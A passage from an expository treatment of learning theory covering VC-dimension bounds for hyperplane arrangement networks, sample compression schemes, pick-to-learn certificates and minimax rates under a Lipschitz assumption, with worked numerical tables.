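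Fix any n inputs and count the possible labellings in two steps. By Sauer's lemma, as before, each unit's hyperplane can divide the n inputs in at most (en/(d+1))^(d+1) ways. The k units together can do so in at most the k-th power of that number of ways. Once the divisions are settled, the inputs occupy at most C(k,≤r) cells, and the later layers choose one of two labels for each. Multiplying the two counts gives

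S(n) ≤ (en/(d+1))^(k(d+1)) · 2^C(k,≤r).

The first factor is polynomial in n, and the second is constant once k and r are fixed. Neither factor depends on the number of weights in the later layers.

If the class shatters V points, then 2^V ≤ S(V). Taking logarithms,

V ≤ k(d+1) · log₂(eV/(d+1)) + C(k,≤r).

Since V appears on both sides, one more step is needed for an explicit bound. Let x = V/(k(d+1)), so that the logarithm becomes log₂(ek) + log₂x, and use the inequality log₂x ≤ x/2 + 0.09, which holds for every positive x. The term x/2 contributes V/2 to the right-hand side. Moving it to the left and doubling gives

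V ≤ 2·C(k,≤r) + 2k(d+1)·log₂(3k).

Wang and Scott's main result, their Theorem 3.6, is

V ≤ 8 · ( k(d+1) + k(d+1)(1 + ⌈log₂k⌉) + C(k,≤r) ),

where ⌈log₂k⌉ is log₂k rounded up. The two bounds have the same form: a term for the cells and a term for the freedom to move the hyperplanes. Direct counting has smaller constants and always gives less than a quarter of the value in Theorem 3.6. For fixed d and r, with r at least 2, both bounds are of order k^r.

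Both also hold if the later layers are too small to compute every Boolean function, because the network's function class is then a subset of the HANN class and cannot shatter any set that the HANN class cannot.

### A lower bound from one point per cell

Place k hyperplanes in general position, so that they create exactly C(k,≤r) cells, and put one point in each cell. Every point then has its own list of signs. For any desired labelling, let h assign each list the label of its point. The class therefore shatters these points without moving a single hyperplane, and

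V ≥ C(k,≤r).

V can be larger than the number of cells. A single line in the plane creates two cells, but V is 3 because the line can also move. If d and r are fixed and r is at least 2, the ratio of V to the number of cells tends to 1 as k grows, because the upper bound on V derived above exceeds C(k,≤r) only by a term of order k log k, while C(k,≤r) grows like k^r.

No better proof can give a useful VC-dimension guarantee for a HANN with too many cells. If the hyperplanes can create more cells than there are training examples, and the later layers can label the cells freely, then the VC dimension V exceeds the number of examples n and the guarantee is vacuous.

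### The cost of an arbitrary Boolean function

The exponentially many weights come from the requirement that the later layers be able to compute every Boolean function of k signs. Mukherjee and Basu (2017), in *Lower bounds over Boolean inputs for deep neural networks with ReLU gates*, note that one hidden layer of 2^k ReLU units is enough. The construction uses one unit for each possible list of signs. If θ is the list assigned to a unit and s is the list it receives, the unit can compute

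max(0, θ·s − k + 1),

where θ·s is the sum of the products of corresponding signs. If the lists agree, θ·s equals k and the unit outputs 1. If they differ anywhere, θ·s is at most k − 2 and the unit outputs 0. Exactly one unit is therefore active for any input, and its outgoing weight is the label for that list. Each of the 2^k units has k incoming weights, so the layer has k·2^k of them, plus the biases and outgoing weights.

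Networks made entirely of threshold units also need exponentially many connections, relative to the number of inputs, to compute every Boolean function. Baldi and Vershynin define a network's capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions it can compute on binary inputs. For fully connected threshold networks with k inputs and at least four units in every layer before the output, their upper bound implies that the capacity is at most k times the number of connections. There are 2^(2^k) Boolean functions of k inputs, so such a network has a capacity of 2^k if it can compute them all, and it needs at least 2^k/k connections.

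Wang and Scott also infer the converse for two hidden layers, that widths of order 2^(k/2)/√k, or about 2^k/k connections, are sufficient for every Boolean function. The theorem they cite from Baldi and Vershynin does not establish this. It estimates the capacity only up to a constant factor, so a network could have a capacity of the right order and still be unable to compute most functions. It also requires k to be at least three times the base-2 logarithm of each hidden layer's width, a condition these widths violate for large k. This gap does not affect the main result, because the ReLU construction already supplies a network with exponentially many weights.

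### Sixty-two lines and a million examples

Suppose the inputs have two features, there is no linear layer (d = r = 2), and the threshold layer has k = 62 units, and so 186 weights including biases. With the ReLU construction, the later layers have 62 · 2⁶², or about 2.9 × 10²⁰, weights. With one million training examples, that is about 290 trillion weights per example. No computer could store such a network, so the case is purely mathematical.

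The 62 lines create at most 1,954 cells, so V is at least 1,954. For the upper bound, shattering n points requires

2ⁿ ≤ (en/3)^186 · 2^1954,

and this fails from n = 4,164 onwards. V is therefore at most 4,163, whereas Theorem 3.6 gives 27,536. Baldi and Vershynin state a sharper count for a single threshold unit, which in the plane can label n points in at most n² − n + 2 ways. Using this in place of Sauer's lemma lowers the upper bound on V to 3,409.

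The Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality then limits the generalisation gap. With the growth-function bound above, n = 10⁶ and 95% confidence, the limit is

√( 32 · (186·ln(en/3) + 1954·ln 2 + ln 160) / n ) ≈ 0.35.

If a HANN in this class gets 5% of one million training examples wrong, its true error is at most about 40%. This guarantee is weak but better than guessing. Ten million examples would lower the limit on the gap between training error and true error from about 35% to 12%. With one million examples, Baldi and Vershynin's sharper count lowers it to 31%.

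Using the growth function directly in the calculation matters here. The general formula based on Sauer's lemma gives a limit of 93% with V = 4,163 and 201% with V = 27,536, because the lemma covers the fastest growth possible for a given V. In a HANN, the cells contribute a fixed factor of 2^1954, and only the 62 lines can produce new labellings as points are added.

The guarantee weakens quickly in higher dimensions. The table keeps 62 hyperplanes and a million examples, with r = d. For five dimensions, it uses S(n) = 2ⁿ.

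| Dimensions | Maximum number of cells | Guaranteed limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 24% |
| 2 | 1,954 | 35% |
| 3 | 39,774 | 99% |
| 4 | 597,619 | 366% |
| 5 | 7,068,621 | 471% |

The limit is vacuous in four or more dimensions. In five dimensions, the class can shatter more than seven million points, so a million training examples do not constrain it in the worst case. To keep 62 hyperplanes when there are many more features, a HANN needs a linear layer that reduces the features to two or three weighted sums.

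### Replacing the threshold units with ReLU units

The proof fails if the 62 threshold units are replaced with ReLU units. The lines where the units switch on and off still create at most 1,954 cells, but the list of active units no longer determines the input to the later layers. An active ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum, which varies within a cell, so the later layers can give different labels to points in the same cell.

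The effect on V is enormous. Keep the 2⁶² ReLU units of the next layer and place 2⁶² + 1 points along the positive horizontal axis, at positions t₁, t₂ and so on from left to right. Let one first-layer unit pass on the horizontal coordinate t unchanged, and give the other 61 units outgoing weights of 0. The i-th unit of the next layer computes max(0, t − tᵢ), and the output is

c + a₁·max(0, t − t₁) + a₂·max(0, t − t₂) + …

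As a function of t, the output is piecewise linear, and its slope can change at each of the points. If we set c to the label of the first point, we can choose a₁ so that the output equals the second label at t₂, a₂ so that it equals the third label at t₃, and so on. This produces any labelling, even though all the points can lie in a single cell. V is therefore greater than 4.6 × 10¹⁸, and each new unit in the later layer raises this lower bound by one.

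Units with a limited number of output levels fall between these extremes. A unit that rounds its weighted sum to q levels divides the input space with q − 1 parallel hyperplanes, so the cells can be counted in the same way, but with more hyperplanes. In the plane, 62 units with four levels each create at most 17,206 cells. With 256 levels, which eight bits can encode, the maximum is about 123 million, and a million examples are again far too few.

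Limiting the number of distinct outputs from the threshold layer therefore limits V in a way that limiting the precision of the weights could not. The threshold layer of a HANN gives the same output for every point in a cell, so later layers cannot separate those points even if their weights are real numbers of unlimited precision.

### The lookup-table objection

A table with one entry per cell could do everything a HANN does. One may therefore object that the HANN's overparametrisation is artificial, because it represents a small table with a huge number of redundant weights. In the example with 62 lines, once the lines are fixed, at most 1,954 of the 2⁶² hidden units ever output anything other than 0.

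The redundancy is easy to remove because 62 lines divide the plane into at most 1,954 cells. So 1,954 ReLU units are enough if their incoming weights can depend on which lists of signs occur. This reduces the number of incoming weights from 2.9 × 10²⁰ to about 121,000.

An even smaller network first combines the 62 signs into one weighted sum, with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on, so that each list of signs gives a different number. It then applies the chain of straight segments from the ReLU example to this number, using 1,953 ReLU units with three weights each. Including the threshold layer, the network has about 6,100 weights.

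| How the later layers store the table | Weights in the later layers |
|---|---|
| One ReLU unit for every possible list of signs | 2.9 × 10²⁰ |
| Threshold units that can compute every Boolean function | at least 7.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| One ReLU unit for every cell | about 121,000 |
| One weighted sum, then 1,953 ReLU units | about 5,900 |

All these networks have the same function class and therefore the same V. With a million training examples, the smallest network has about 160 examples per weight, so it is not overparametrised. Its V is between a third and just over half of its number of weights, much as the usual rule of thumb suggests. On a related question, Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) prove a new bound on the size of a threshold circuit that must match a function specified on only some of its inputs, in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*.

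The objection is right about the number of weights. The example gives no reason to think that the extra weights are useful, and it does not explain why ordinary overparametrised networks predict well. But anyone who rejects HANNs for their redundancy would have to reject every other overparametrised network with a small V. By Sauer's lemma, any class with a V well below n can produce only a small fraction of the 2ⁿ labellings of n points. With 62 lines and a million points, for example, fewer than 5,700 bits are enough to specify any labelling the class can produce. Many settings of an overparametrised network's weights must therefore give the same labels on the training inputs if its V is small.

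Redundant weights in the later layers don't weaken the guarantee, which covers every setting of the weights, including the one training finds. A designer can therefore widen those layers, perhaps because wider layers are easier to train. The linear network with 8,101,000 weights had the same property, but it could only draw a flat boundary through the origin. A HANN can label 1,954 regions separately, and with more hyperplanes it can follow a curved boundary more closely. Each additional hyperplane also raises V, so as the training set grows, k must grow slowly enough for V/n to keep falling.

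## Proving the bound by sample compression

Wang and Scott bounded the VC dimension of HANNs by sample compression rather than by counting labellings. They showed that whenever a HANN fits a training set perfectly, a small part of that set and a short string of bits are enough to recover all the labels. A class that allows this for every training set cannot have a large VC dimension. This method gives a weaker constant than the direct count, but it also leads to guarantees for individual trained networks, including ordinary ones.

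### Four examples that fix a rectangle

Suppose a classifier labels points in the plane +1 inside some rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides, and −1 outside it. From any number of points labelled this way, keep only the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest positive points, and draw the smallest rectangle that contains them. No positive point lies further left, right, up or down than these, so the new rectangle contains all the positive points. It also lies inside the original rectangle, so it contains no negative points. At most four examples therefore determine the labels of all the others, however many there are.

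Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth turned this idea into a general definition in 1986. A sample compression scheme for a function class consists of two fixed rules. The compression rule takes any list of examples that some function in the class labels correctly, and outputs at most m of those examples and at most b bits of side information. The reconstruction rule takes only this output and produces a classifier, which must label every example in the original list correctly but need not belong to the class. The limits m and b must not depend on the length of the list. The size of the scheme is s = m + b, so the rectangle scheme has size 4.

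*Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) explains how a short message also limits the true error directly. If we fix in advance which m positions in the training list to keep and what the bits will be, the reconstructed classifier depends only on the examples in those positions, so the other n − m examples act as a fresh test set. A classifier with true error above ε labels them all correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^(n−m). Adding up this probability over all choices of positions and bits gives the guarantee. With 50,000 training examples, the reconstructed rectangle has a true error of at most 0.09% at 95% confidence.

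### Why short messages force a small VC dimension

Littlestone and Warmuth's theorem implies that a class with a compression scheme of size s has VC dimension V ≤ 8s. *Compression and VC-Dimension* (Naslund, 2017) gives a short proof by counting messages.

Suppose the class shatters some set of 8s points. Every one of the 2^(8s) labellings of these points then needs its own message, because the reconstruction rule must recover the labelling from the message alone. If the scheme keeps at most m examples, it has s − m bits left for side information. A message that keeps i examples involves a choice of i points out of 8s, their i labels, and the bits. Summing over i from 0 to m, the number of messages is less than

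2^(s+1) · C(8s,s).

For s = 1 this is 32, while there are 256 labellings. For large s it grows roughly like 2^(5.35s), still far below the 2^(8s) labellings. There are fewer messages than labellings, so the class cannot shatter 8s points.

The factor 8 is chosen for convenience, and the same counting argument works with 5. Even with 5, the theorem can be loose, since it only shows that V is below 20 for rectangles, whose VC dimension is 4.

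### Compressing the training set of a HANN

Take a training set that some HANN with d features, k hyperplanes and a linear layer of width r labels perfectly. The message has to let the receiver rebuild k hyperplanes that sort the training examples as the original ones do, and then label the occupied cells. Wang and Scott do this in six steps:

1. **Move every example clear of every hyperplane.** If an example lies exactly on a hyperplane, shift the hyperplane slightly, without changing the sign of any example. Then multiply each threshold unit's weights and bias by a positive number large enough that its weighted sum is at least 1 or at most −1 on every example.
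2. **Take the minimum-norm solution.** For each unit, consider all weights w and biases b that give every example its old sign with a sum of magnitude at least 1. Step 1 shows that there are some. Choose the one with the smallest |w|² + b².
3. **Find the examples that fix this solution.** For each hyperplane, d + 1 examples are enough, which makes k(d+1) in total.
4. **Store them.** Each comes with one bit for its sign and ⌈log₂k⌉ bits for the number of its hyperplane.
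5. **Store one labelled example from every occupied cell.** There are at most C(k,≤r) of these.
6. **Reconstruct.** The receiver solves the minimisation problems from step 2 using only the examples stored in step 4, and obtains the same hyperplanes. The examples from step 5 then fill in the lookup table.

Step 3 relies on Carathéodory's theorem. For one hyperplane, combine w and b into a single vector u with d + 1 entries. For each example xᵢ, let aᵢ be the vector (xᵢ, 1) multiplied by the example's sign, so that the requirement becomes aᵢ·u ≥ 1. At the minimum, u is a sum of terms λᵢaᵢ with λᵢ ≥ 0, taken only over examples with aᵢ·u = 1. By Carathéodory's theorem, u can be written in this form using at most d + 1 of these examples.

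These examples determine u without the rest. If another vector u′ meets their requirements, then

u′·u = Σ λᵢ(aᵢ·u′) ≥ Σ λᵢ = Σ λᵢ(aᵢ·u) = |u|²,

so u′ is longer than u unless the two are equal. For instance, take examples on the number line at −3 and −1 with sign −, and at 1 and 4 with sign +. The minimum-norm solution is w = 1 and b = 0, and the examples at −1 and 1 fix it. (Wang and Scott's written proof omits the condition that only examples with aᵢ·u = 1 may appear in the sum. The argument needs this condition, but adding it changes nothing else.)

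In step 5, the minimum-norm hyperplanes may create more than C(k,≤r) cells because, unlike the original hyperplanes, they need not come from an r-dimensional space. The training examples still occupy at most C(k,≤r) of these cells, because each example has the same signs as in the original HANN.

### The size of the scheme and the lost constant

Adding up the stored examples and bits gives

s = k(d+1) + k(d+1)(1 + ⌈log₂k⌉) + C(k,≤r),

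and multiplying by 8 gives Wang and Scott's Theorem 3.6. In the earlier example with 62 lines in the plane, 186 examples and 1,302 bits fix the lines, and up to 1,954 examples label the cells. The size is 3,442, which accounts for the earlier limit of 27,536 on V, compared with 4,163 from direct counting.

The multiplication by 8 has a gap. Naslund's count treats the kept examples as an unordered set, but Wang and Scott's reconstruction rule uses their order to match each example with its bits. Ordering m examples can add roughly m·log₂m bits of information, which for large m is more than the count allows. To close the gap, one can use a rule agreed in advance to sort the examples that determine the hyperplanes, then list their bits in that order. The number of possible messages then stays below 2^(8s), so Theorem 3.6 holds as stated.

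The constant is worse than in direct counting because the messages record which example represents each cell, and that choice doesn't affect the labelling. Many messages therefore describe the same labelling, and the count includes them all. The direct count uses one bit per cell, for its label. The compression scheme stores an example for each cell, and choosing s points out of 8s adds about 4.35 bits per point. Counting the messages of this particular scheme exactly, instead of multiplying by 8, lowers the limit on V from 27,536 to roughly 12,500, which is still three times the direct bound.

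The scheme gives a stronger guarantee when it is used directly. If a HANN with 62 lines fits a million training examples perfectly, the classifier that the scheme reconstructs has a true error of at most 1.7% at 95% confidence. The earlier limit of 35% on the generalisation gap is much harder to guarantee because it also covers HANNs that make training errors.

### Stable schemes

About 95% of that 1.7% comes from allowing for every choice of the kept examples. A scheme avoids most of this contribution if it is stable, meaning that deleting examples it did not keep never changes which ones it keeps. The rectangle scheme is stable because deleting a negative point or a point inside the rectangle doesn't change the outermost positive points.

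Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, study the best known bound for stable schemes, which they call preferent. Suppose such a scheme keeps m of n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance that a new example would change the kept set is at most the ε that solves

n · C(n,m) · (1 − ε)^(n−m) = δ · Σ C(j,m) · (1 − ε)^(j−m),

where j runs from m to n − 1. If the reconstructed rectangle mislabels a new point, that point must be a positive one outside it, and adding it would change the kept set. So ε also limits the rectangle's true error. The difference from the general bound grows with the number of kept examples:

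| Kept examples, out of 50,000 | General bound on true error | Bound for stable schemes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09% | 0.025% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.2% |

Paccagnan and Tirlea prove that stability alone cannot give a better bound. They construct stable schemes for which the bound fails with probability arbitrarily close to δ when the data are numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

Wang and Scott point out that their scheme is not stable. It starts from a HANN that fits the whole training set, and deleting an example might change which HANN it starts from. They leave open whether HANNs have a stable scheme, or at least one in which the order of the kept examples does not matter. Sorting the kept examples makes their order irrelevant, but requires one more bit per kept example to mark whether it fixes a hyperplane or labels a cell. Stability is harder because the choice of hyperplanes would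 have to stay the same after every deletion.

### Does a small VC dimension allow short messages?

Littlestone and Warmuth also asked about the converse, whether every class with a finite V has a compression scheme of bounded size. The stronger sample compression conjecture is that a size of order V is always enough. (Naslund credits the conjecture to their 1986 paper, others to a 1995 paper by Sally Floyd and Warmuth.) Since V ≤ 8s, no scheme can be smaller than V/8. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) notes that if the conjecture is true, the information one must keep from a sample depends on the same quantity as the number of examples needed for learning, up to constant factors.

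HANNs satisfy the conjecture when d and r are fixed and r is at least 2. Wang and Scott's scheme then has size C(k,≤r) plus a term of order k log k. Since V is at least C(k,≤r), the size exceeds V by at most a small fraction when there are many hyperplanes. The conjecture is harder to prove for arbitrary classes, which have no hyperplanes for a scheme to use.

Early general schemes kept a number of examples that grew with log n. Moran and Yehudayoff found the first whose size depends only on V. It stores several small groups of examples, trains a classifier on each, and takes a majority vote:

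1. However one weights the training examples, some group of order V of them is enough to train a classifier that is right on at least two thirds of the total weight.
2. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is then a probability distribution over such classifiers under which a randomly drawn one is right with probability at least 2/3 on every training example.
3. A limited number of classifiers drawn from this distribution can still have a correct majority everywhere. The scheme stores the group of examples behind each one, plus bits that say which example belongs to which group.

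The number of classifiers in step 3 is at most of the order of the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension after functions and points swap roles. The dual VC dimension is always below 2^(V+1), but it can be exponential in V, so the size of the scheme can be too.

### The 2026 proof of a near-quadratic bound

*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reduced the compression size from exponential in V to order V² log² V. Cogentic, a multi-agent AI system from Google running on the Gemini 4 Carbon model, found the proof autonomously. It was prompted to resolve the conjecture or, failing that, to prove a polynomial or subexponential bound, and was given no hints about the approach. It first found a scheme of order V¹⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors, and improved the exponent to 6, to 3 and finally to 2. The search cost about $344 at current prices.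 The human authors, who include Warmuth and Moran, then simplified the proof and related it to earlier work.

The new scheme also ends in a vote, but it avoids storing a separate group of examples for each voter. It works as follows:

1. Before seeing any data, put all functions in the class in some fixed order.
2. Store a set of order V² log² V training examples without their labels. Sort the functions in the class into groups that agree on all these examples, and let the first function in each group represent it. The receiver can work out the representatives from the stored examples alone. By Sauer's lemma, their number is polynomial in the number of stored examples.
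3. Choose the stored examples so that some weighting of the representatives puts at most a quarter of the weight on wrong answers at every training example.
4. Find voting weights by repeated correction. In each round, pick the training example on which the most weight is wrong, and reduce the weight of the representatives that mislabel it. After a number of rounds of order V log V, the vote with the average weights is right on every training example.
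5. Store the examples picked in step 4 with their labels, and bits that give their order. The receiver repeats the corrections and arrives at the same vote.

Step 3 is the hard part. The proof starts with no stored examples and with all the weight on one function that fits the labels. Each round moves weight towards earlier functions within each group, as far as a small error allowance permits, and then adds stored examples that split the groups. The rounds stop once the representatives carry enough weight, either already or after a final batch of examples. Until then, each round spreads the weight over more groups, which raises the entropy of the group weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, by more than 1/128 of a bit.

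Sauer's lemma keeps the number of groups small, and the entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of that number. The process therefore stops after on the order of V log V rounds, and each round adds at most order V log V examples. At that point the representatives carry at least a quarter of the total weight. At any training example, at most a sixteenth of the total weight is wrong, so at most a quarter of the representatives' weight is wrong.

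This theorem is about growth rates and does not give a practical method. With the explicit constants in the proof, the bound on the number of stored examples exceeds two billion even for V = 1. Cut-off rules on the number line have VC dimension 1, and for them it is enough to store the rightmost example labelled +1.

Whether a compression scheme of linear size always exists is still an open question. In March, Li (2026), in *Labeled Compression Schemes for Concept Classes of Finite Functions*, announced a scheme of size exactly V for such classes and said the conjecture was resolved. Two papers from November 2026 still describe it as open, one by Cai and colleagues and one by Chernikov (2026), *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*. Chernikov proves that every class has a scheme of exponential size whose reconstructed classifier always belongs to the class, which the majority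 votes do not guarantee. Cai and colleagues also note that no class with two labels is known to need more than V labelled examples. With infinitely many possible labels, some learnable classes have no compression scheme of bounded size.

### Pick-to-learn

Compression can also provide a guarantee for one trained network, whatever the VC dimension of its class. If training used only a few of the available examples, those examples are the message. Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti (2023), in *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm*, turned this into a procedure that works with any training method:

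1. Start from a network whose initial weights do not depend on the training data.
2. Evaluate it on all training examples not yet picked, and pick the one with the largest loss.
3. Train the network on the examples picked so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss on every remaining example is below a chosen threshold.

Anyone who has the picked examples, the initial weights and the random seed can rerun the training and get the same network. The scheme is also stable, because deleting an example the procedure never picked does not change which example has the largest loss in any round. The tighter bound therefore applies. If the procedure picks 1,000 of 50,000 examples and the network labels all the others correctly, its true error is at most 2.2% at 95% confidence.

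This calculation does not use the number of weights p. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) points out that two models of different sizes have the same guarantee if they reach the same training loss with the same number of kept examples. The paper applies the method to DistilBERT, a language model with tens of millions of weights. Unlike a VC bound, the guarantee is only available after training, because the number of kept examples depends on the data.

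Paccagnan and colleagues report bounds on MNIST that compare favourably with those from PAC-Bayes theory and from held-out test data. *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025) extends the procedure to networks that learn several tasks one after another.

One drawback of pick-to-learn is that it replaces ordinary training. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use it to certify a network that has already been trained in the usual way. They train a second network, the surrogate, with pick-to-learn and bound its error by compression. They then measure how often the two networks disagree on examples that neither was trained on, and these examples need no labels. The first network can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the surrogate's error rate plus the rate of disagreement.

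Bazinet and colleagues tried this with a small convolutional network on MNIST and with ResNet18, an image network with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10. They also used surrogates with other kinds of guarantees. The table gives their upper bounds on the original network's error, at about 99% confidence and averaged over five runs.

| How they certified the surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
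| Pick-to-learn | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Training on a random subset, testing on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Compressing the weights | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| *Measured test error of the original network* | *0.5%* | *5.8%* |

None of these bounds is vacuous, even though ResNet18 has more than 200 weights for every training image. For pick-to-learn, the MNIST bound is about eight times the measured error. The CIFAR-10 bound is weak, but it is below the 90% error of random guessing among ten classes. Pick-to-learn loses accuracy when it keeps fewer examples, and hard images both lower its accuracy and increase the number of examples it keeps.

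The best result in the table comes from training on a random subset chosen without looking at the examples. The remaining examples form an ordinary test set, and the bound needs no penalty for the choice of subset, so the result does not really depend on compression. This simpler method gives the stronger certificate when enough labelled data is left over for testing. Pick-to-learn is useful mainly when labelled examples are too scarce to set aside, because it can train on any of them and still derive a guarantee from the ones it did not pick.

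## Keeping the VC dimension sublinear as the sample grows

With a fixed number of hyperplanes, a HANN's VC dimension V does not change as the training set grows, so its generalisation gap shrinks to zero. The classifier may still be poor, because a few large cells cannot follow a complicated boundary between the classes. Adding hyperplanes makes the cells smaller but also raises V. Wang and Scott let the number of hyperplanes k grow with the sample size n, slowly enough that V/n still tends to zero. They prove that the error then falls at the fastest rate any learning method can guarantee, provided the probability of each label varies smoothly with the input.

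### The Lipschitz assumption

Suppose all inputs lie in the unit cube [0,1]^d, and let η(x) be the probability that an input x has the label +1. The best possible classifier outputs +1 where η(x) is at least ½ and −1 elsewhere. Its true error is called the Bayes error, and a classifier's excess error is its true error minus the Bayes error. Choosing the less likely label at x adds |2η(x) − 1| to the probability of a mistake there. If η(x) = 0.7, the label +1 is wrong 30% of the time and −1 is wrong 70% of the time, so choosing −1 adds 40 percentage points.

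If η can be any function, no learning method can guarantee a rate. Wang and Scott therefore assume that η is Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant L,

|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

for all x and x′, where ‖x − x′‖ is the ordinary distance between them. With L = 1, for example, η cannot fall from 0.9 to 0.4 over a distance of less than 0.5.

The assumption allows any distribution of inputs, but it rules out some simple problems. If every point in the left half of a square is labeled −1 and every point in the right half is labeled +1, η jumps from 0 to 1 at the dividing line, so no L is large enough.

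### The histogram argument

Cutting each axis of the cube into m equal slices takes m − 1 hyperplanes per axis, or k = d(m − 1) in total, and produces m^d small cubes with sides of length 1/m. The histogram classifier gives each small cube the label that is more likely there. It belongs to the HANN class because the later layers can give each small cube any label.

The histogram classifier's excess error is small because η cannot change much within a small cube. If η stays on one side of ½ throughout a cube, the histogram's label is the best choice everywhere in it. Otherwise, because η is continuous, it equals ½ at some point x′ in the cube. Every point in the cube is within √d/m of x′, so |2η(x) − 1| is at most 2L√d/m throughout. The excess error is therefore at most 2L√d/m.

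Wang and Scott use this classifier only as a yardstick. The empirical risk minimiser has a training error no higher than the histogram classifier's, so its excess error is at most the sum of three terms:

1. the minimiser's generalisation gap, which uniform convergence limits to order √(V/n)
2. the histogram classifier's own gap, which Hoeffding's inequality makes negligible because this classifier does not depend on the training data
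3. the histogram classifier's excess error, at most 2L√d/m

The table gives this sum for inputs in the plane, with a million examples and L = 1, at roughly 95% confidence. The calculation uses the growth-function bound for HANNs and the explicit constants of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality.

| Slices per axis, m | Lines, k | Limit on the minimiser's gap | Limit on the histogram's excess error | Limit on the minimiser's excess error |
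|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 14% | 35% | 50% |
| 16 | 30 | 22% | 18% | 40% |
| 32 | 62 | 35% | 9% | 44% |
| 64 | 126 | 59% | 4% | 63% |
| 128 | 254 | 103% | 2% | 105% |

The cells are too coarse if we use few lines, but we lose the guarantee on the gap if we use many. The best of these choices is m = 16, which still gives a weak guarantee.

### Choosing the number of hyperplanes

For fixed d, V is of order m^d. The gap term is then of order √(m^d/n) and the histogram term of order 1/m. Their sum is smallest, up to a constant factor, when the two are equal:

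√(m^d/n) = 1/m, so m^(d+2) = n and m = n^(1/(d+2)).

This gives V of order n^(d/(d+2)), V/n of order n^(−2/(d+2)) and an excess error of order n^(−1/(d+2)), so V is sublinear in n for every d. In the plane (d = 2), V grows like √n and the excess error falls like n^(−1/4). A million examples give m ≈ 32 and k = 62, as in the earlier example with 62 lines.

(For d = 1, the general bound on V has an extra factor of log k, which the proof overlooks. The result still holds, because k cut-offs on a line allow at most k changes of label, and so V is exactly k + 1.)

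Wang and Scott compare their rate with a lower bound that Jean-Yves Audibert and Alexandre Tsybakov published in 2007. For every learning method, there is some source with a Lipschitz η on which the expected excess error is at least a constant times n^(−1/(d+2)). The HANN result matches this bound, so n^(−1/(d+2)) is the minimax rate.

A comparison with coin tossing shows why no method can do better. Let η be slightly above ½ in some of the small cubes and slightly below it in the others, in an unknown pattern. Since η has to pass through ½ between neighbouring cubes of different kinds, it can differ from ½ by only about 1/m. It takes about m² tosses to tell a coin that favours heads by 1/m from one that favours tails by 1/m. Each cube receives about n/m^d examples, which is too few if m^(d+2) is somewhat larger than n. Any method then picks the wrong label in a fixed share of the cubes,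 which raises the probability of error on a point in each of those cubes by an amount of order 1/m.

In this worst case the labels are almost pure noise, and even the best classifier is wrong nearly half the time. Labels are far less noisy in a task like recognising cats in photographs. Audibert and Tsybakov's paper is mainly about the faster rates possible when η is rarely close to ½.

### A misprint in the theorem

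Wang and Scott's Theorem 5.2 gives the order of k as n^(1/(d+1)) in both the preprint and the version published at ICLR 2022. The exponent must be a misprint for 1/(d+2), which appears in the sentence before the theorem, the discussion after it and the proof.

With the printed exponent the theorem is false. V would be of order n^(d/(d+1)), which is still sublinear, but √(V/n) would be of order n^(−1/(2d+2)), which shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/(d+2)). For some data distributions, the minimiser's excess error really is of order √(V/n). Suppose inputs are drawn uniformly from the shattered set used in the lower bound on V, which has one point in each of the C(k,≤d) cells, and η is ½ + c everywhere, which is Lipschitz. An empirical risk minimiser then gives each point the majority label of its training examples. If c is about √(V/n), a fixed share of these majorities are wrong by chance, and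 each wrong label raises the error probability at its point by 2c. In the plane, the excess error is then of order n^(−1/6) instead of n^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, that is 10% instead of 3% for a million examples.

### How many weights "exponentially many" means

If one ReLU unit stands for each possible list of signs, the later layers have k·2^k incoming weights. Since k is only of order n^(1/(d+2)), the number of weights grows like 2 to the power of a constant times n^(1/(d+2)), up to the factor k. This is much slower than 2ⁿ but faster than any fixed power of n, because n^(1/(d+2)) eventually exceeds any multiple of log n. The preprint describes the number of weights as "exponentially larger than n", but the growth is exponential in k. The table shows the growth in the plane.

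| Examples, n | Lines, k | Maximum number of cells | Cells per example | Incoming weights, k·2^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 18 | 172 | 0.017 | 4.7 million |
| 10⁶ | 62 | 1,954 | 0.0020 | 2.9 × 10²⁰ |
| 10⁸ | 198 | 19,702 | 0.00020 | 8.0 × 10⁶¹ |

For comparison, 2ⁿ is already about 10³⁰¹⁰ in the first row.

Neither the bound on V nor the rate depends on these weights. The theorem therefore shows that a hugely overparametrised HANN can still learn at the optimal rate, but it does not show that the extra weights help.

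### Ten features, and 784

The rate becomes very slow in higher dimensions. Halving n^(−1/(d+2)) takes 2^(d+2) times as many examples, or 16 times as many for two features and 4,096 times as many for ten.

The VC guarantee is even worse. For a million examples with ten features, n^(1/12) is about 3.2, so m = 3 and k = 20. Twenty hyperplanes in ten dimensions can create 616,666 cells, and V is at least as large. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound on the gap is then at least 370%, which is vacuous. The network also may not be overparametrised. With ReLU units, the later layers have about 21 million incoming weights, but with threshold units the proven minimum is only 2²⁰/20, or 52,429 connections, far fewer than the million examples.

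V is also sublinear for d = 10, but this is visible only when the sample is enormous. The next table uses n = m¹², following the theory.

| m | k | Examples, n | Maximum number of cells | Cells per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 20 | 531,441 | 616,666 | 1.2 |
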